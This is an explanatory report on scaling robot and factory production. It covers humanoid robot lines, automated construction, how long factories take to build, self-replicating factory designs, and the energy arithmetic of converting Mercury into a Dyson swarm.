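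XPeng, an electric car maker, started a production line for its IRON humanoid robot on 8 September. At the launch, a robot completed automated final assembly and walked off the line by itself, according to Xinhua's *XPeng starts humanoid robot production line, targets mass production by year-end* (2026). XPeng says more than 80% of the line's core manufacturing processes are automated. Xinhua notes that humanoid makers have traditionally relied on small batches and a lot of manual assembly, so this would be a considerable advance.

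The percentage is hard to interpret because XPeng hasn't said which processes it counts as core, what people do in the others, or how many people work on the line. On a line where machines do eight of ten processes, people could still do most of the work, measured in hours, if the other two are slow tasks such as threading cables through joints.

The line is designed to complete one robot every two and a half minutes at full capacity, according to XPeng (2026). That would be more than 200,000 a year if it never stopped, but production on that scale has not begun. In September, XPeng (2026) planned to start mass production by the end of the year. Its chief executive, He Xiaopeng, still spoke of the end of the year on 16 November, according to Tesla Mag, but on 25 November the company gave the date as January 2027. It has announced no production volume, and BGR's *Xpeng's New Iron Humanoid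 Robot Isn't A Toy* (2026) reported after the November event that it had not sold any robots.

XPeng plans to send its first IRON robots to its car showrooms to greet customers and explain the cars, rather than put them to work on the line that makes them. He Xiaopeng conceded that the robot's hands are still at an early stage, which limits the tools it can use, according to MarketBeat's *XPENG Maps Out 2027 Robotaxi Launch and Mass Production*. The robots therefore don't yet add to the capacity for making more robots. UBTech has gone a little further, with some of its humanoids working in the plant that builds them.

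### How fast robot production is growing

Denain and Rivière estimated how many robots of each type the world made in 2025, and how quickly production had grown since 2022:

| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | About 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | About 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | About 570,000 | 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | About 33 million | 3.5 years |
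| Drones | About 16 million | 2.7 years |

Across all the categories, robot production doubles about every three years on average, but production of the arms that do most of today's factory work is growing the slowest. Humanoid production is growing the fastest, but Denain and Rivière don't regard this as a reliable trend, because it started from a tiny base and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing.

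Official Chinese figures suggest that growth in factory robots has picked up. Kanchwala (2026), in *China's UBTECH Opens World's First 10,000-Unit Humanoid Robot Factory*, reports that China made 635,056 industrial robots in the first seven months of 2026, 28.5% more than in the same period of 2025. Growth at that rate would double production in under three years. But the seven-month total exceeds Denain and Rivière's estimate for the whole world in a year, so the Chinese statisticians are probably counting more kinds of machine.

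A humanoid factory also needs components from other factories. UBTech's vice-president, Pang Jianxin, told Global Times that mass-producing complex components would be extremely difficult without China's supply chain, unless a company gave up all cost advantages. Most components are plentiful, though. Manufacturers make about 7 billion cameras a year, so even a million humanoids would hardly affect the supply.

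The scarcest component is the precision reducer, a gearbox between a motor and a joint. An electric motor spins fast but with little turning force, and the reducer trades speed for force so that a small motor can lift a heavy limb. A humanoid has 20 to 40 of them. Denain and Rivière assume that six are planetary, for joints that bear a lot of weight, and four are cycloidal, often used in elbows. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers and 2 million cycloidal ones a year. Either supply is enough for at most about 500,000 humanoids a year, roughly 30 times production in 2025.

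Thirtyfold growth is about five doublings, so humanoid production would reach this limit in two and a half years if it kept doubling every six months. A single line running day and night at XPeng's design speed would use about 40% of the reducer supply, if IRON needs as many reducers as the robot in the estimate. The limit is lower in practice because other industries also use reducers, and robots with elaborate hands might need three or more times as many.

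The limit will probably rise as manufacturers expand. Making reducers requires tolerances of thousandths of a millimetre but not the clean rooms that chip factories need, and Chinese companies are investing heavily. Denain and Rivière think it is reasonable to expect reducer production to at least double by 2028 and at least quadruple by 2030. Above about a million humanoids a year, other parts could run short, including torque sensors and the roller screws that turn a motor's rotation into straight-line motion.

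They also consider what would happen if robots became able to do most manual work and demand soared at the end of 2027. New factories would take six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries, so much of 2028 would go into building capacity. They think a production rate of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year is clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million is plausible. More than 15 million would require things to go unusually well.

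Earlier emergencies give some idea of how quickly manufacturers could scale up robot production. American fighter plane production grew by a quarter each year before the Second World War mobilisation, and by a factor of 2.8 each year during it. Synthetic rubber took four years to become a large industry, even with huge government investment. A robot that could replace most manual workers might attract even more money, but wartime governments could also order whole industries to change what they made.

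Building ten million humanoid robots a year would require about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. Denain and Rivière estimate that it would take about 40,000 people to build the factories and another 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. They assume ordinary human workers, engineers and managers throughout. They mostly leave out robots helping to build more robots, which they expect to speed up production only after companies have put many capable robots to work.

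## How much of building a factory can machines do today?

Machines now move earth without operators on a few sites, and contractors have tested automatic concrete placing. People still do nearly all the work that turns a finished shell into a working plant. Full automation would require machines to take over all six stages below, which overlap on most projects.

| Stage | What machines do without an operator in 2026 | What people still do |
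|---|---|---|
| Site preparation | Dig, haul, spread and compact earth on a few sites | Set the plan, drive most of the trucks, free stuck machines |
| Foundations | Rough digging; concrete placing in trials | Fix steel reinforcement, build moulds, pour and finish |
| Structure | Some crane lifts | Join beams and columns, fit walls and roof |
| Pipes and wiring | Single tasks such as drilling holes | Almost everything |
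| Installing equipment | Very little | Position, level, anchor and connect each machine |
| Commissioning (testing the plant until it works properly) | Run programmed test sequences | Find and correct faults, approve the result |

### Moving earth

Automated construction has probably gone furthest at the Naruse Dam in northern Japan. The dam is 114.5 metres high and 755 metres long, with a volume of 4.85 million cubic metres, according to *成瀬ダム堤体打設工事 現場見学会* (2023), a report on a site visit. The contractor Kajima built most of it from cemented sand and gravel, which machines spread in layers and compact. *A4CSEL*, by the Kajima, Maeda, Takenaka Civil Engineering Joint Venture, explains that Kajima fitted ordinary machines with satellite positioning, laser scanners and computers instead of designing special ones.

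A plant mixes the material and conveyor belts carry it about 800 metres to the dam. Driverless trucks take it from there to driverless bulldozers, and driverless rollers follow. Kajima's *CSGダムにおける自動ダンプトラックを用いた材料運搬システム* (2025) reports that one person controlled up to seven trucks, whereas the usual method, in which drivers fetch the material from the plant, would have needed 11 people. Kajima ran this haulage system for a total of three and a half months.

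*自動化施工システムA4CSEL®による DXソリューション* (2024), by the Kajima engineers 出石 and 浜本, describes how three controllers in a distant control room ran 14 machines at a dam site, working in shifts day and night. To avoid turning round, the trucks reverse for up to 600 metres, which would be very hard for a human driver. Scheduling software takes about ten minutes to plan a 12-hour shift with some 30 machines and 1,500 tasks. In May 2023 the site set a Japanese record by placing 281,000 cubic metres in a month. At that rate, placing the dam's whole volume would take about 17 months.

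These are Kajima's own figures, and the drop from 11 people to one applies only to haulage, not to the mechanics, surveyors and engineers. A dam of this type also suits automation unusually well, because the machines repeat one short cycle thousands of times. At the sloping edges, where the work became irregular, a person operated an excavator by remote control. On a more ordinary earthmoving job near Sendai, Kajima automated only one bulldozer and one roller, and drivers brought the soil in four trucks.

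Digging is harder to automate than spreading, because the ground's resistance changes with every scoop. In August 2026 Bedrock Robotics, whose founders came from Waymo, announced that its excavators were working on active sites in Texas and Nevada with nobody in the cab. Oitzman (2026), in *Bedrock Robotics’ first operator-free excavator deployments take off*, reports that they clear ground, move earth from high spots to low ones and make the rough cuts for foundations. If a machine stops making progress, it signals for human help.

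According to Construction Dive, a site manager first sets the plan, and the excavator stops if a person comes too close. Bedrock has not yet automated the dump trucks, bulldozers and loaders that work alongside it. Fox News reported that the launch involved a single machine at the Nevada site.

Bedrock had earlier tested its excavators on a 130-acre factory site in Phoenix, Arizona. ENR's *Bedrock Robotics Excavators Remove 65,000 Cubic Yards of Dirt on Southwest Project* reports that the excavators loaded more than 65,000 cubic yards (about 50,000 cubic metres) of earth and rock into trucks driven by people. This was less than a fifth of Naruse's record monthly volume. Equipment World's *Bedrock Robotics Deploys Industry's Largest Supervised Autonomous Excavator Test* reports that people supervised the machines throughout.

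### Concrete, frames and panels

Contractors have made less progress with concrete, which must go into moulds around steel bars and sets within hours. At Japan's Shin-Maruyama Dam, a group led by the contractor Obayashi wants to use one control room for every step from crushing the stone to pouring the concrete. *令和２年度 新丸山ダム本体建設第１期工事*, a summary from Japan's infrastructure ministry, describes three trials by the group. The first tested automatic earthmoving, the second had several machines work together, and the third reduced the swing of a bucket hanging from a cable crane. Each trial covered one part of the process, so the group has yet to show that the whole process can run unattended.

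On an earlier dam, Obayashi used robots to polish the concrete surfaces and raise the moulds as the structure grew. Global Construction Review reported that productivity rose by only about 10%, because people stood by to monitor and guide some of the machines. Obayashi hoped eventually to cut building time by 30%.

Most factories have a frame of steel or precast concrete. A crane lifts each beam while workers guide it into position and bolt or weld it. Kajima has introduced automatic operation for a tower crane at Naruse Dam, according to DRONE.jp's *鹿島建設、成瀬ダムでタワークレーンの遠隔操作と自動運転を実現* (2024), but moving a load is easier than joining the beams, which people still have to do.

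Prefabrication avoids some of this difficulty. A manufacturer can make wall panels or whole sections of pipework indoors, where robots work best, so the site crew has fewer joints to make. Concrete printers instead build walls on site by laying down one strip of material on another. But a printed wall is only a small part of a building, and people still add most of the reinforcement, the roof, the doors and the wiring.

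Robots can install equipment when it consists of many identical pieces, as on a solar farm. PV Tech's *You’re going to see a lot more of these* (2026) reports that four robots from the American company Maximo placed 100 megawatts of panels at the Bellefield complex in California, a tenth of its planned solar capacity. Each robot places more than one panel a minute and 400 to 500 in a shift. An executive told The Robot Report that a manual crew places 250 to 300 a day. The Chinese company Trina claims that its robot places up to 90 panels an hour, three to four times the speed of manual work, according to Solarserver's *Trina* (2026).

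Maximo's robots raise output per worker by less than their speed suggests. Crews using them install up to 24 panels per person per hour, nearly double the usual figure in the region. At one panel a minute per robot, that implies about two and a half people for each robot. Placing panels is also only one of the jobs on a solar farm. If it takes a quarter of the labour, doubling output per person in that job saves an eighth of the total.

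Maximo's chief commercial officer, Nick Hegeman, expects contractors to need a different kind of robot for each process, and each kind changes how they plan, buy and deliver. He thinks a contractor with no robots cannot take on ten suppliers at once, and advises starting with one.

Fitting out a factory is much less repetitive than building a solar farm. Pipes and cables turn corners, pass through walls and cross one another in cramped spaces. Hilti, a maker of construction tools, sells a robot that drills holes in ceilings from a digital plan, but a worker moves it and other workers hang the pipes. Production machines come in many shapes and small numbers, and fitters may have to level them to within a fraction of a millimetre. During commissioning, software can open every valve and start every motor in turn. When a motor doesn't start, an engineer has to find out whether the cause is the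 motor, the cable, the program or the drawing.

### Why a building site is harder than a production line

In a factory, the product moves past fixed machines, but on a building site the machines have to move around the product, and their surroundings change every day as the building grows. Rain turns a firm track into mud. Kajima's trucks lost their satellite signal when they stopped beneath the loading equipment, so the company had to develop a second way to determine their position.

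Engineers can justify spending months adjusting a robot that will repeat a weld a million times, but a contractor builds most structures only once, so a single project must bear the cost of adapting the machines. 出石 and 浜本 explain that Kajima must still convert its machines itself, because manufacturers' standard products don't include versions that accept outside commands. A dedicated data network pays for itself only on a large, long project.

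The trades also depend on one another. Electricians can't run cable along a wall until it is built, and a late delivery of steel delays everyone who follows. Faster digging therefore shortens the project only if the next crew is ready to start early. An inspector usually has to check reinforcement before workers cover it with concrete, because nobody can see it afterwards. Japan has no law or official manual for automated construction machines, so Kajima writes its own rules. Its engineers want the authorities to settle who is responsible after an accident.

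Kajima makes the site more like a factory by breaking the work into small, standard movements and scheduling them with software derived from production planning. This works when a project involves a lot of one kind of work, as a dam does. A car plant involves many kinds, so designers would have to simplify its layout and joints before machines could build it the same way.

### Decades of flat productivity

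Output per worker has long grown slowly in construction. According to 出石 and 浜本, productivity in Japan rose by about 14% in manufacturing over some 20 years but stayed flat in construction. They blame one-off projects, the weather and, above all, the dependence on individual skill. Two operators may take quite different times to do the same task, so the work deviates from the plan, and managers struggle to measure by how much.

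The American record is worse. Output per construction worker is lower than it was around 1970, according to official figures. Some economists suspect that the statistics understate output, because new buildings have better wiring and insulation than old ones, and a price index may count these improvements as inflation. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the number of homes built per worker, which is measured without a price index, hasn't risen either. Other economists blame planning rules and local opposition, which keep projects small and give builders little reason to invest in machinery.

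How much robots can help depends on which side of the dispute is right. Driverless machines would directly address variable human skill, but if permits and small firms are the main cause, better machines will help much less until the rules change. The past record is also weak evidence about machines that can work alone, because for most of that time contractors could buy only machines that needed an operator.

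### How long a factory takes to build

Most factories take one to two years to build. Tesla's Shanghai plant is the usual example of a fast build, and it is often said to have taken 168 days. Bloomberg Businessweek's *Elon Musk Set Up His Shanghai Gigafactory in Record Time*, citing the Xinhua news agency, specifies 168 working days from the permits to the electricity connection. Caixin Global (2021) also counts working days. At five working days a week, 168 working days is nearly eight months. Tesla's *TSLA Update Letter 2019 3Q* (2019) says the company built the plant in ten months.

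| Date | Stage reached in Shanghai |
|---|---|
| 24 October 2018 | Public consultation on environmental effects opens |
| 29 December 2018 | Building work may begin after this date |
| January 2019 | Tesla breaks ground |
| 17 October 2019 | Central government approves car production |
| 23 October 2019 | Tesla reports that trial production has begun |
| 30 December 2019 | Tesla hands the first 15 cars to employees |

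The first two dates come from the encyclopedia entry *Gigafactory Shanghai*, and the last from Fortune's *Tesla Just Delivered Its First China-Built Cars in Shanghai* (2019). The whole process took about 14 months, including roughly two months of approvals before construction could start. Approvals continued after construction. TechNode (2019) reported in late October that Tesla was still finalising its manufacturing licence.

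An analyst told Bloomberg Businessweek that he was surprised by how quickly Tesla's Shanghai factory was approved. Tesla had strong government support and quickly obtained land and loans from state-owned banks. It had largely built its plant near Berlin by the end of 2021, but the state of Brandenburg gave its final approval only in March 2022. In Texas, the company needed up to 17 months from the start of construction to its first limited production. Tesla built quickly in Shanghai again with its battery plant, which made its first product nine months after construction began, according to Lin-gang Special Area's *Tesla Shanghai Gigafactory marks 4 million vehicles*.

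Equipment deliveries can take as long as the building work. Standard machinery arrives within weeks, but specialised equipment may take more than a year. More construction robots would not shorten that wait unless the supplier could also produce faster. Chip plants take longer to build than car plants because they need extremely clean rooms and hundreds of specialised machines. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC began building its first plant in Arizona in 2021 and started volume production there in late 2024.

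Some of the construction time is spent waiting for concrete to harden or for the weather to improve. Engineers usually specify the strength that concrete must reach after 28 days, although crews can often build on it sooner. Heat and additives speed up the hardening, precast parts avoid most of the wait on site, and other work can continue in the meantime. On a car plant, curing probably adds weeks rather than months. Weather can cause longer delays. Snow at Naruse limits the placing of material to about seven months a year, however many machines are available.

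Labour accounts for much of the rest, and machines that work through the night could shorten it. Kajima scheduled 70-hour runs at Naruse in the peak season, according to BTW Media. But earthmoving robots can save only a limited amount of time. If site preparation takes two months of a ten-month build, doing it twice as fast saves one month.

Refits show roughly how long the work takes once a factory's building is up. Denain and Rivière estimate that converting an existing American car plant takes six to ten months, even with the foundations, walls and roof in place. Ford needed eight to ten months to convert its Louisville plant to electric vehicles. By comparison, a new plant in China usually takes 10 to 12 months in all. Denain and Rivière therefore treat the production line as a bigger factor than the building around it, since engineers must install precision equipment, prove that it works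 and develop the manufacturing process. Robots that only dig and pour concrete would leave most of the build time unchanged.

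## Can machines make all the machines they need?

Building a new factory takes more than robots that can dig, weld and pour concrete. Someone or something must also make its furnaces, motors, bearings and computer chips, and the machines that produce those. Armstrong and Sandberg's condition that equipment can build more equipment requires making all of these. Engineers call a set of machines that can together produce another such set a self-replicating system, though no single machine in it has to copy itself. The equipment it starts with is its seed.

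### Von Neumann's constructor

Many people have argued that machines can't reproduce. NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982), the report of a 1980 summer study, lists their usual reasons. One is that a machine can make only something simpler than itself, as an assembly line builds cars that couldn't build an assembly line in any number. Another is that the machine would need a complete description of itself. Since the description is part of the machine, it would have to include a description of the description, and so on without end.

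John von Neumann answered both objections in the 1940s. He imagined a machine with an arm and a memory tape, surrounded by a "sea" of spare parts. The machine reads an instruction, picks up a part and checks whether it is the right one. If not, it throws the part back and tries another. It joins the right parts until it has built a body identical to its own, but with a blank tape. Then it copies its own tape onto the blank one and switches the new machine on.

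There is no regress because the machine uses the tape in two ways. It follows the tape's instructions to build a new machine, and it copies the tape's symbols without acting on them. The tape therefore only has to describe the machine's body, including the device that copies tapes. Similarly, a living cell reads its DNA to make proteins and copies the DNA in a separate operation before it divides.

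The objection about complexity fails too, because what the machine builds depends on the tape. Von Neumann defined a universal constructor as a machine that can build any finite machine from a fixed set of kinds of parts, given an unlimited supply of each. If the constructor is itself made of those parts, it can build a copy of itself. He described the machine in the sea of parts only informally. His proof concerns an abstract version on an infinite grid of squares, where each square is in one of 29 states and changes according to its own state and those of its four neighbours. The proof shows that self-replication involves no contradiction, but not how to manufacture physical parts such as ball bearings.

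The sea of parts leaves out most of the work. As NASA points out, the machine is supplied with parts that are already fairly complex. The choice of parts can make the problem trivial. For example, a robot could "reproduce" just by inserting a fuse into another robot that was otherwise complete. A real factory has to start from ore, so its seed must include mines, refineries and workshops as well as assembly equipment.

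### NASA's factory on the Moon

One team at the 1980 study designed a factory that would start from lunar soil. Robert Freitas, who edited the study's report with William Gilbreath, also described the design in a conference paper, Freitas and Zachary (1981). The seed weighs 100 tons and covers a disc 120 metres across. It has eight main subsystems:

| Subsystem | What it does |
|---|---|
| Transponder network | Lets robots find their position by radio |
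| Paving robots | Melt soil with focused sunlight to make a floor of basalt slabs |
| Mining robots | Dig and haul soil, level the ground, bury waste |
| Chemical processing | Separates the soil into the elements the factory uses |
| Fabrication | Casts and machines parts, draws wire, makes electronics |
| Assembly | Stores parts, joins them and inspects the result |
| Computer | Schedules and controls the work |
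| Solar canopy | Supplies power from a roof of solar cells |

After landing, the robots take a year to lay the floor and unpack the equipment. The factory then makes 100 tons of its own components a year, which is enough for one copy of itself.

The team chose both figures without a finished design. Freitas and Zachary call the one-year replication time a trial value. They chose 100 tons partly because it was roughly what four Apollo missions could have carried to the Moon, and partly because some equipment doesn't work below a certain size. The smallest practical plant for extracting elements with acid, for example, weighs about a ton. They then estimated the mass and power of each subsystem and found the totals consistent with a 100-ton seed that runs on about 1.7 megawatts. They describe these numbers as crude and the design as a proof of principle.

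The growth figures also depend on how the factories share the work. If each one builds only its own copy, there are 512 factories after ten years, including a year of setup, and they make about 51,000 tons a year. Freitas and Zachary get their headline figure of a million tons a year after ten years by assuming that all the factories work together on one copy at a time, so that each new one starts contributing sooner. This cuts the doubling time from a year to about eight months and raises the output twentyfold.

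Even the slower version is far better than a plant that can't replicate. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) cites an estimate that a non-replicating 100-ton lunar plant would need 6,000 years to make a million tons of solar cells.

### Freitas's starship

Freitas had already designed a replicator for a starship in *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe* (Freitas, 1980), assuming space and manufacturing technology about ten times better than that of the time. The probe would carry its seed to another star and use the materials there to build more probes. Freitas and Merkle give the seed's mass as 443 tons, its initial power consumption as 412 megawatts and its doubling time as 53.7 years. Armstrong and Sandberg keep this design as a fallback, with the seed's mass rounded to 500 tons.

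*Comparison of Reproducing and Nonreproducing Starprobe Strategies for Galactic Exploration* allows 500 years for each copy of the whole starship, which weighs 107,000 tons without fuel, about 240 times as much as the seed. The seed takes about eight doublings, or some 430 years, to grow that much, so the paper allows 500 years to build a giant factory complex, which then makes one starship every 500 years.

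Freitas worked on both designs within about a year, yet the lunar factory would copy itself more than 50 times as fast as the probe and use less than a hundredth of the power. This gap shows how uncertain the replication times are. More calculation went into the probe's 54 years, since Freitas scaled its equipment from the known performance of ore-processing plants, while the lunar team chose one year as a reasonable value. But he also gave the probe a much harder task by assuming that its machines would contain 84 chemical elements, some of them very scarce, in roughly the proportions that American industry used in the 1970s. The lunar factory would use only 18.

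### Matter, energy and information

A production system's closure is the share of its parts, materials, energy and instructions that it supplies itself. Freitas and Zachary divide closure into matter, energy and information. A system has matter closure if it can make all its parts from the materials around it, energy closure if it can generate enough power in the right form, and information closure if it can direct all the work without outside help. A lunar factory that relied on remote operators on Earth would lack information closure even if it made all its own parts and power.

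A factory must also make enough of each part, and quickly enough. When designers find a part that it can't make, they add a machine to make it. But that machine has parts of its own, and some of those may need yet more machines. This process ends only if each part adds, on average, less than one new part. If designers start with a list of 1,000 parts and each adds an average of 0.9 new parts, the additions are 900, 810, 729 and so on, and the total approaches 10,000. Using standard parts in many different machines keeps the average down.

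Freitas and Zachary could be more exact about raw materials. For each element, they calculated how much lunar soil the factory must process to make a kilogram of product:

*R* = *O* / (*E* × *I*),

where *O* is the element's share of the product, *I* is its share of the soil, and *E* is the fraction that the factory recovers, which they took to be 0.93. If an element makes up 1% of a machine but only 0.1% of the soil, each kilogram of machine requires about 11 kilograms of soil. The factory can extract all the elements from the same soil, so the one with the highest *R* determines how much it must dig.

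| Composition of the machines | Number of elements | Soil needed per kilogram for full closure |
|---|---|---|
| American industry, 1972–76 | 84 | 2,984 kg |
| American use of non-fuel minerals, 1968 | 28 | 1,631 kg |
| NASA's lunar factory | 18 | 45 kg |

In all three cases, 2 to 14 kilograms of soil is enough for more than 90% closure. Almost all the digging is for the last few per cent, and designers can avoid most of it by doing without rare elements. But the calculation covers only elements, and a factory with plenty of pure silicon still has to turn it into chips.

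### The arithmetic of imports

Freitas and Zachary suggest that it may be cheaper to settle for 90–95% closure and send the rest from Earth. Engineers call these imports "vitamin parts". Freitas and Merkle compare them to vitamin C, which people must get from food. Early studies of lunar manufacturing estimated that 90–96% closure was achievable, but for plants that made products such as solar cells, not copies of themselves.

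If a factory makes a share *c* of its own mass, each imported ton supports 1/(1 − *c*) tons of factory. At 96% closure that is 25 tons, and at 99% it is 100 tons. For a 100-ton seed, the required imports are:

| Closure by mass | Factory per imported ton | Imports for the 1st doubling | Imports for the 11th | Imports for the 21st |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 tons | 10 tons | 10,240 tons | 10.5 million tons |
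| 96% | 25 tons | 4 tons | 4,096 tons | 4.2 million tons |
| 99% | 100 tons | 1 ton | 1,024 tons | 1.05 million tons |
| 99.9% | 1,000 tons | 0.1 tons | 102 tons | 105,000 tons |

Imports have to double whenever the factory does, so better closure only delays the point at which they reach a given level. Raising closure from 96% to 99% cuts imports to a quarter, but two doublings later they are back where they were. Raising it from 96% to 99.9% delays them by a little over five doublings, which is only about five years for a factory that doubles every year.

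Suppose the supplier can send at most 1,000 tons per doubling period. At 96% closure, the factory can keep doubling until it weighs about 25,000 tons, which takes eight doublings from a 100-ton seed. After that it adds 25,000 tons per period, so its growth becomes linear. To keep doubling, it must either reach 100% closure or buy from a supplier that grows as fast as it does.

### Why chips and precision parts come last

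Vitamin parts are usually light and hard to make, such as microchips, ball bearings and precision instruments. Freitas and Merkle quote an engineer named Friedman, who thinks the important figure is the ratio of the equipment's weight to its product's weight. Making a few ounces of microchips takes many tons of machinery, a ratio that Freitas and Merkle put at about 35,000 to one.

Steel parts, by contrast, can be made quickly. Shubov (2021), in *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System*, looked up how long industrial machines take to produce their own weight in product. A 25-ton machine for making thin steel pipe needs two days, and machines that make nuts need 10 to 26 days. He estimates 12 to 20 days for a whole chain of about five machines. These are times for making parts, not complete machines, so they are not replication times, but they suggest that shaping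 metal would not delay a replicating factory for long.

A factory that used a few ounces of chips would have to copy an entire chip plant to achieve full closure. That is absurd for a 100-ton seed factory but sensible for an economy that uses billions of chips, where the plant is a small part of the total. Electronics therefore sets a minimum size for a closed system, though nobody knows what it is.

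Precision parts are hard to make because a machine tool's errors carry over into the parts it makes. If those parts go into the next machine tool, the errors can build up from copy to copy. People have long known how to make accurate surfaces without starting from accurate ones, for example by grinding three metal plates against one another in turn until all three are flat. An automated factory would need such methods, along with instruments to measure the results.

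Freitas and Merkle expect machines that build with individual atoms to avoid the problem, because such machines would make parts as small as their own. A proposed arm of four million atoms that placed a million a second would handle its own mass in four seconds, but no one has built such an arm.

### Starting crude or keeping people

*Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2013) proposes reaching full closure in stages. The first equipment on the Moon would weigh 7.7 tons and could not copy itself. It would include five excavators, two chemical plants, a metal refinery, eight 3D printers and three humanoid robots. People on Earth would operate the robots by remote control.

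This equipment would build a second generation that was cruder than the first. Its poor alloys would make each machine two and a half times as heavy, and its electronics would come from Earth. Later generations would make better materials and more of their own electronics, starting at 90% in the third generation and reaching 95%, 99% and 100% in the next three. Metzger and colleagues compare this to starting with the machines of the 1700s and working forward to the present, except that the engineers already know what to invent.

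In a spreadsheet model of a plan to build industry on the Moon, landing 12 tons over about 20 years produces an industry of 156 tons with 60 humanoid robots. A faster version, with 41 tons landed, reaches as much as 40,000 tons and 100,000 robots. If the Moon never makes its own chips, the weight of chips needed from Earth grows exponentially, and launching them soon becomes too expensive.

The model shows that the masses and production rates could be consistent, but not that the machines could do the work. Metzger and colleagues chose the electronics percentages as targets rather than deriving them from designs for chip-making equipment. They assumed that each printer makes half a kilogram of parts an hour, while commercial printers of the time managed 0.10 to 0.15 kilograms. At the commercial speed, a generation could take ten years to build the next. They also expect that, after a couple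 more decades of progress in robotics, robots will build chip-making machines on the Moon "as easily as human workers build them on Earth". This assumes full automation at the hardest step. More usefully, they would accept chips with far fewer transistors than Earth's, which would make the first chip plant simpler.

Shubov proposes giving up information closure. His "guided" factory makes nearly all its parts from local materials, but people run it, and it imports the most complicated machinery. Operators on Earth would control a factory on the Moon, but astronauts would have to live beside one on Mercury or Mars, because radio signals take minutes to arrive there. He thinks a fully autonomous factory may be so difficult that people will build one only after colonising the solar system.

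The guided factory is closer to what engineers could attempt now, since they wouldn't have to automate every repair and decision. But it would also have to import people. Shubov expects the number of astronauts to slightly less than double each time the factory doubles. After ten to twelve doublings, the factory would have tens of thousands of astronauts and several million tons of equipment. If it doubled every year, it would soon need new staff faster than any population could raise them. Only Metzger and colleagues' plan, if it worked, would meet the equipment condition without human labour.

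Both plans start with an incomplete system and grow it, as does a more recent proposal. *Self-Replication Technology for Ubiquitous Space Exploration*, a 2024 space congress paper, describes a 10-ton seed that grows to 100 tons before it begins to copy itself. Starting small reduces the launch weight, but the seed must then be able to make the equipment it lacks.

### What physical machines have done

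Since the 1950s, people have built simple machines that copy themselves from ready-made parts. The geneticist Lionel Penrose made hooked blocks that stayed separate when he shook them in a tray. If he added a linked pair, loose blocks joined up in the same pattern. The chemist Homer Jacobson built a model railway on which a linked pair of carriages assembled a second pair from loose ones.

In 2005, Hod Lipson's group at Cornell University demonstrated a robot made of four motorised cubes that built a copy of itself in about two and a half minutes. The researchers supplied the cubes, each already containing a motor and a processor. The robot copied its own structure, but the result is fairly close to NASA's example of the robot with the fuse.

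Adrian Bowyer started the RepRap project at the University of Bath to develop a 3D printer that makes parts for more 3D printers. In 2008 its first model printed the plastic parts for a second machine, which made up about half of that machine's components, not counting screws and other fasteners. A person bought the motors, metal rods and electronics and put the machine together. The design has since spread to many hobbyists, who assemble the printers themselves.

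In 2021, American researchers reported that small clumps of frog cells could sweep loose cells into piles, and that these piles developed into new clumps able to do the same. The researchers supplied the loose cells, which were alive and already contained all the machinery they needed to live.

The cubes can only assemble parts made elsewhere, and the printer can make some parts but cannot assemble them. No published demonstration appears to have combined both abilities in a system that starts from raw materials and makes its own motors and electronics. Shubov wrote in 2021 that nobody had built a self-replicating factory, and there is no sign that anyone has since. The closest that industry has come, as of 2026, is a plant such as UBTech's in Liuzhou, where humanoid robots carry materials while people and other machines assemble more humanoids.

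### The network that already copies itself

Industry as a whole makes all its own equipment. Freitas and Merkle quote Friedman's argument that the factories of the United States must be able to produce more of their own kind, "or where else did they come from?" Every lathe and blast furnace came from earlier machines and the people who worked them. Existing industry is much stronger evidence than a paper design, because it already makes chips, bearings and everything else on the list of vitamin parts.

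The system that copies itself is the worldwide network of mines, refineries, toolmakers and factories. No single site can do this, however large. Freitas and Merkle cite Ford's River Rouge complex near Detroit, which made its own iron, steel, glass and engines from raw materials and came close to making everything its cars required, but it produced cars and tractors rather than another such complex. Even the United States is too small today, because its most advanced chip plants depend on lithography machines from the Netherlands.

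Metzger and colleagues reach a similar view in their work on lunar industry. They avoid calling it a "self-replicator" because neither businesses nor living species copy themselves in isolation. They expect specialised sites to trade with one another, so a single laboratory could make chips for the whole Moon.

An obvious objection is that the network on Earth includes people. Freitas and Merkle reply that a manufacturing economy counts as self-replicating if it produces all its own structure, whoever controls it. That definition is fair, but an economy can meet it without being fully automated. The network has closure in matter and energy, but people supply much of the control and handwork. Freitas and Merkle cite computer viruses, which copy themselves without human help, as evidence that machines could supply the control as well. The comparison is weak because a virus copies only instructions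 and depends on computers that others have built.

Automating production on Earth therefore doesn't require fitting all of industry into a 100-ton seed. Machines still have to take over human labour, but they can do this one task at a time while the rest of the industrial network keeps supplying parts. A robot maker can start far short of closure and buy what it can't make, as UBTech does from China's component suppliers. This works as long as the suppliers can expand along with the robot maker.

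## How does automation make a planet-sized job possible?

Armstrong and Sandberg assume that machines on Mercury could make everything they needed. They calculate that the machines would take 31 years and 85 days to turn the whole planet into solar collectors.

The collectors would form a Dyson swarm, a cloud of separate satellites around the Sun that together catch most of its light. A full sphere at Mercury's distance from the Sun has an area of 4.21 × 10²² square metres. Mercury has a mass of 3.3 × 10²³ kilograms, so half of it would provide 3.92 kilograms for each square metre, enough for a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick. Armstrong and Sandberg expect a real collector to be a far thinner film on a frame of struts.

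### The feedback loop

Collectors supply power to Mercury, where machines dig up rock and throw it into space with electromagnetic launchers. A factory in orbit makes the rock into more collectors, which send back more power. Armstrong and Sandberg make five assumptions about this loop:

1. The collectors deliver a third of the sunlight they catch to Mercury as usable energy.
2. The first power source is one square kilometre of solar panels on the planet's surface.
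3. A tenth of the energy lifts material into space. The rest goes into breaking chemical bonds and refining, or is wasted.
4. It takes five years to turn rock into collectors and put them in the right orbit.
5. Half of the planet's material is suitable for collectors.

These figures are enough to work out the first five years by hand. Lifting a kilogram off Mercury for good takes about nine megajoules.

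| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Sunlight on 1 km², at about 9,000 watts per square metre | 9 GW |
| Usable third | 3 GW |
| Tenth of that for lifting | 0.3 GW |
| Rock lifted at 9 MJ per kilogram | 33 kg per second |
| Rock lifted in five years | 5.3 million tons |
| Usable half | 2.6 million tons |
| New collectors at 3.92 kg per square metre | About 670 km² |

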